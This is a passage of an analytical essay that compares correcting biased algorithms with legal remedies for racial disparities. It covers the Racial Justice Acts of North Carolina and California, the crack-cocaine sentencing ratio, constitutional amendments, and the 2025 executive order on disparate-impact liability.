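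Marcus Robinson won the first such case in April 2012. Justice Earls (2020), in *State v. Ramseur*, sets out what followed. Two months later, legislators amended the Act so that statistics alone were no longer enough and statewide figures no longer counted. They also removed the provision on victims' race, the subject of the main finding in Georgia. In June 2013 they repealed the whole Act and declared all pending claims void. According to Courthouse News, the governor at the time said the Act had effectively halted the death penalty.

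In 2020 the state's highest court ruled that the repeal could not cancel claims that prisoners had already filed, because the federal and state constitutions forbid legislators to make a punishment harsher after the crime. About 140 prisoners regained the right to pursue their claims, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *North Carolina Supreme Court Strikes Down Racial Justice Act Repeal*. TRT World's *Judge finds racial bias in death penalty case in North Carolina* reports that a judge ruled for one of them, Hasson Bacote, in February 2025. The judge found that in one county every Black defendant in a capital case had received a death sentence, compared with 45 percent of similar white defendants. He did not find that the evidence proved statewide bias, and the state said it would appeal. The governor had already commuted Bacote's sentence.

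The Act was in force for less than four years, so a statute can be as short-lived as a software setting. But people who had already filed claims when it was repealed could still enforce it. When US immigration officials edited their risk program so that it never recommended release, nobody they arrested afterwards had a right to be assessed by the old version.

California passed its own Racial Justice Act in 2020. It covers all criminal charges and sentences. Defendants do not have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate, and prosecutors must give them the data they need. Sutton (2025), in *Data, Disparities, and Discrimination*, describes an early success in Contra Costa County. A judge reviewed about 90 gang-murder cases and found that prosecutors had disproportionately sought the harshest charges against Black defendants. The judge then dismissed those charges for four men. Sutton points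 out that a fuller comparison would have included cases in which prosecutors could have brought gang charges but didn't.

Few defendants have repeated that success. *Assembly Bill 1958* (2026), a fact sheet by the Act's author, Kalra, reports that by March 2026 courts appeared to have fully decided only four claims based on disparities, and that just one had succeeded. Some prosecutors say that assembling the data will take years or that their systems never recorded it, and defence lawyers have to request nearly identical data again in each case. Kalra was promoting a bill to remove these obstacles, so he had a reason to emphasise them, but one successful claim in more than five years is still very low for a state with 58 counties. In June 2026 the California Supreme Court issued its first four rulings on the Act. It overturned the death sentence of a Black man whom a prosecutor had compared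 to a Bengal tiger. But California Courts Newsroom's *California’s Racial Justice Act Goes to Court* (2026) reports that two justices thought the rulings otherwise narrowed the Act's protections.

### One hundred to one

The cocaine dispute is closer to a system adjustment, because it was about a single ratio. In 1986 Congress set a five-year minimum sentence for dealing 5 grams of crack or 500 grams of powder cocaine. The two are forms of the same drug, and the law did not mention race. But in 1993, Black people made up 88 percent of those convicted in federal court of dealing crack.

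The US Sentencing Commission writes the guidelines that federal judges use and collects data on their sentences. Its changes to the guidelines take effect unless Congress votes to block them. The Commission is therefore in much the same position as an analyst who can both study a system's outputs and edit the system, although only Congress can change mandatory minimum sentences.

| Year | What happened | Ratio in the statute |
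|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Congress set the thresholds | 100 to 1 |
| 1995 | The Commission voted 4–3 to treat equal amounts alike in its guidelines, and Congress blocked it | 100 to 1 |
| 2007 | The Commission lowered the guideline sentences for crack | 100 to 1 |
| 2010 | Congress raised the crack threshold to 28 grams | 18 to 1 |
| 2018 | Congress let people sentenced under the old ratio ask for shorter terms | 18 to 1 |
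| 2021 | The House voted 361–66 for equal thresholds, but the Senate did not vote | 18 to 1 |

The ratio was still 18 to 1 at the start of 2026. Lack of knowledge or technical difficulty can't explain the delay, since the Commission had reported the racial effect by 1995 and the change involved only one number.

Political agreement was hard to reach. Many politicians feared looking soft on drugs, and some people sincerely believed that crack was more addictive and brought more violence to the places where dealers sold it, including Black neighbourhoods whose residents wanted protection. The dispute was over whether the gap was justified, which is the problem in premise 4. A company could have edited the number in an afternoon, but that would not have settled the dispute.

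The Commission's more modest change in 2007 shortened the sentences of more than 16,000 prisoners, and it came three years before Congress changed the ratio. So an expert body working within legal limits can sometimes move faster than the legislature, if the legislature doesn't stop it.

### From 100 days to 202 years

An amendment to the US Constitution normally needs the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. The 26th Amendment, which lowered the voting age to 18, took 100 days from proposal to ratification in 1971. The 27th, which delays changes to congressional pay until after an election, took 202 years, from 1789 to 1992.

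Both figures count only the time between Congress's proposal and the states' approval. A congressman first proposed lowering the voting age in 1942. In 1970 the Supreme Court allowed Congress to lower it for federal elections but not for state ones. Many states then had a reason to agree quickly, because they faced the expense of keeping two lists of voters. The range also leaves out failed proposals. Members of Congress have introduced more than 11,000 proposed amendments, and only 27 have succeeded.

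This effort gives people a right they can enforce in court against many institutions. The 14th Amendment guarantees equal protection of the law, and it binds every state agency, police department and public school, including those set up long after its ratification in 1868. Editing one hospital's model, by contrast, doesn't help patients at other hospitals. Amendments are also very hard to reverse, and Americans have repealed only one, the ban on alcohol.

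But constitutional rights also have limits. McCleskey relied on the 14th Amendment and lost because the Court would not accept his statistical evidence as proof of discrimination. The 15th Amendment banned racial discrimination in voting in 1870, yet southern states kept most Black citizens from voting until Congress passed a strong enforcement law in 1965. Most constitutional rights also apply only against governments, so rules for a private employer's hiring model have to come from ordinary statutes.

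| | Editing a model | Passing a statute | Amending the US Constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, once people agree | Hours to months | Weeks to years | At least 100 days so far |
| Reach | Later outputs of one system | Every organisation the statute covers | Mainly governments, at every level |
| Who can undo it | Whoever controls the system | A later legislature, or a court | Congress and the states together |
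| Say for those affected | Whatever the owner or the law allows | Elections, public debate and lawsuits | The same, with far wider agreement |

### The case for adjustment

Mullainathan's argument is strongest on speed. Once someone has found a fault and has the power to fix it, few remedies are faster than a software change. The gap between software and legislation is much smaller when measured from the start of the faulty rule. The Dutch student-grant rule lasted more than ten years and the race factor in kidney formulas about two decades, compared with 24 years for the 100-to-1 ratio. The Dutch agency had not checked for a skewed pattern, while Congress knew about the one its ratio produced and kept the ratio.

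The effects of adjusting a model are also easier to measure than those of changing a law. An analyst can run the old and new versions of a model on the same applicants and list every decision that changes, but a court cannot sentence the same defendant under two statutes to compare the results. Comparisons on stored data can still mislead, as they did in Amsterdam.

The owner of a model can also proceed by trial and error, and Amsterdam needed no new law to end its pilot. But any errors affect real people, who may not have agreed to take part. Legislators can also experiment, by trying a rule in one place or giving it an expiry date, though they rarely get results as quickly.

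### Objections to leaving it to the owner

The owner of a model often chooses its values in private. A vendor that equalises false-positive rates and lets the meaning of a high score vary between groups has chosen a side in the COMPAS dispute for everyone else. Katyal (2022) warns in *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* that governments are handing such choices to private contractors, who can often avoid the duties that bind public bodies. But Georgia's juries also made a value judgement in private, and no court could make them explain it. A model's target and threshold are at least written down, so a city council could debate and vote on them if the vendor disclosed them.

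Another complaint is that people get no hearing. Katyal describes a disabled woman in West Virginia whose care budget fell from $130,000 to $72,000 after a contractor began using a secret algorithm. She could no longer stay in her family home, and nobody could tell her which factors had gone into the decision. Houston schools used a private company's secret algorithm to judge teachers, who could not check their scores. Courts sided with the woman and the teachers, which suggests that hearings and adjustable systems can coexist. But both cases involved public bodies, and many people scored by private companies have no comparable right.

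Katyal therefore proposes independent, court-like bodies to review systems that people can't easily challenge in court. She compares this review with the impact assessments that European data law requires. The comparison slightly overstates the independence of those assessments, because the organisation that decides how to use the data normally carries them out itself. A separate reviewer would do more to reassure people who distrust the system's owner.

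Easy reversal is a problem whenever the owner's aims change. In December 2022 the US Attorney General told federal prosecutors to treat crack cocaine like powder cocaine when they chose charges. In February 2025 a new Attorney General told them to pursue the most serious charge they could readily prove, which undercut that policy without a vote in Congress. Defenders of adjustment can fairly reply that the same flexibility lets people undo mistakes, and that North Carolina's legislators also reversed themselves within four years. A law could keep most of the flexibility but require the owner to publish each change and allow time for objections.

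Finally, an adjustment may leave the causes of a gap unchanged. If a hospital selects patients by illness instead of cost, more sick Black patients get a nurse, but Black patients do not become less likely to fall ill. A corrected model is therefore no substitute for better housing or health care, but the model is still worth correcting because those reforms may take decades and the hospital has to choose patients now.

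### What adjustment needs from the law

Adjustments and laws also depend on each other. An analyst needs records and access to them, a standard for which gaps are wrong, and an employer with some reason to act on the findings. Mullainathan makes his case conditional on regulation for much the same reason.

California's Act provides some of these things. An appeals court ruled that a man in Kern County was entitled to the data on racial differences in plea deals that he had sought under the Act, according to The Gault Center's *Castro v. Superior Court of Kern* (2026). The law itself depends on analysts. Sutton found that prosecutors in at least 15 counties had hired the same consulting firm to analyze data for these cases, at a total cost of more than $6 million.

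For American employers, the standard and the reason to act have come largely from the idea of disparate impact. The Supreme Court established it in 1971 in *Griggs*, which concerned an employer that required a high-school diploma for promotion. In 1989 the Court made disparate-impact claims harder to win, and Congress responded in 1991 by writing the standard into Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment. Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* notes that the standard has also applied to housing and credit.

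Jung and colleagues explain why this standard suits algorithms better than the ban on disparate treatment. Most models in lending, medicine and criminal justice do not use race as an input, so an auditor who looks only for different treatment will correctly report that race had no direct effect. Duke Power's diploma rule and the health-care algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs would both pass that test.

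On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an order to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), agencies must give such cases low priority and review pending investigations, lawsuits and court settlements that rely on the standard. The administration argues that disparate-impact liability pushes organisations to balance outcomes by race.

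An engineer who retrains a model to close a racial gap could face a discrimination complaint like the one against New Haven. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled against the city for throwing out the results of a promotion exam because too few Black firefighters had done well. The Court held that the city had treated the successful candidates worse because of race. But disparate impact law does not require equal outcomes, since an employer can defend a rule that is necessary for the job. An employer can also replace an irrelevant criterion with a better one, as Duke Power could have done, without choosing anyone by race.

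The order's effects have depended on who has to agree to a change. An agency can change its own priorities quickly, and the federal employment commission told its staff to close, by the end of September 2025, complaints based only on disparate impact. In December the Justice Department removed the disparate-impact standard from its rules for organisations it funds, which include many police departments. But a president can't repeal the 1991 provision, and workers can still sue under it. The law-firm network L&E Global therefore considers the order's phrase "maximum degree possible" more limited than it sounds (*USA*, 2025).

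A rejected applicant who wants to sue over a hiring model now has much less help from the federal government. The employment commission has investigators who can demand records that the applicant can't see. Employers therefore have less reason to fear a disparity in their own figures or to look for one, though it is too early to say how many have stopped looking. Some states are adding their own rules. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, whatever the intent. The president's order also told the Attorney General to consider whether federal authority overrides state rules on disparate impact, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*.
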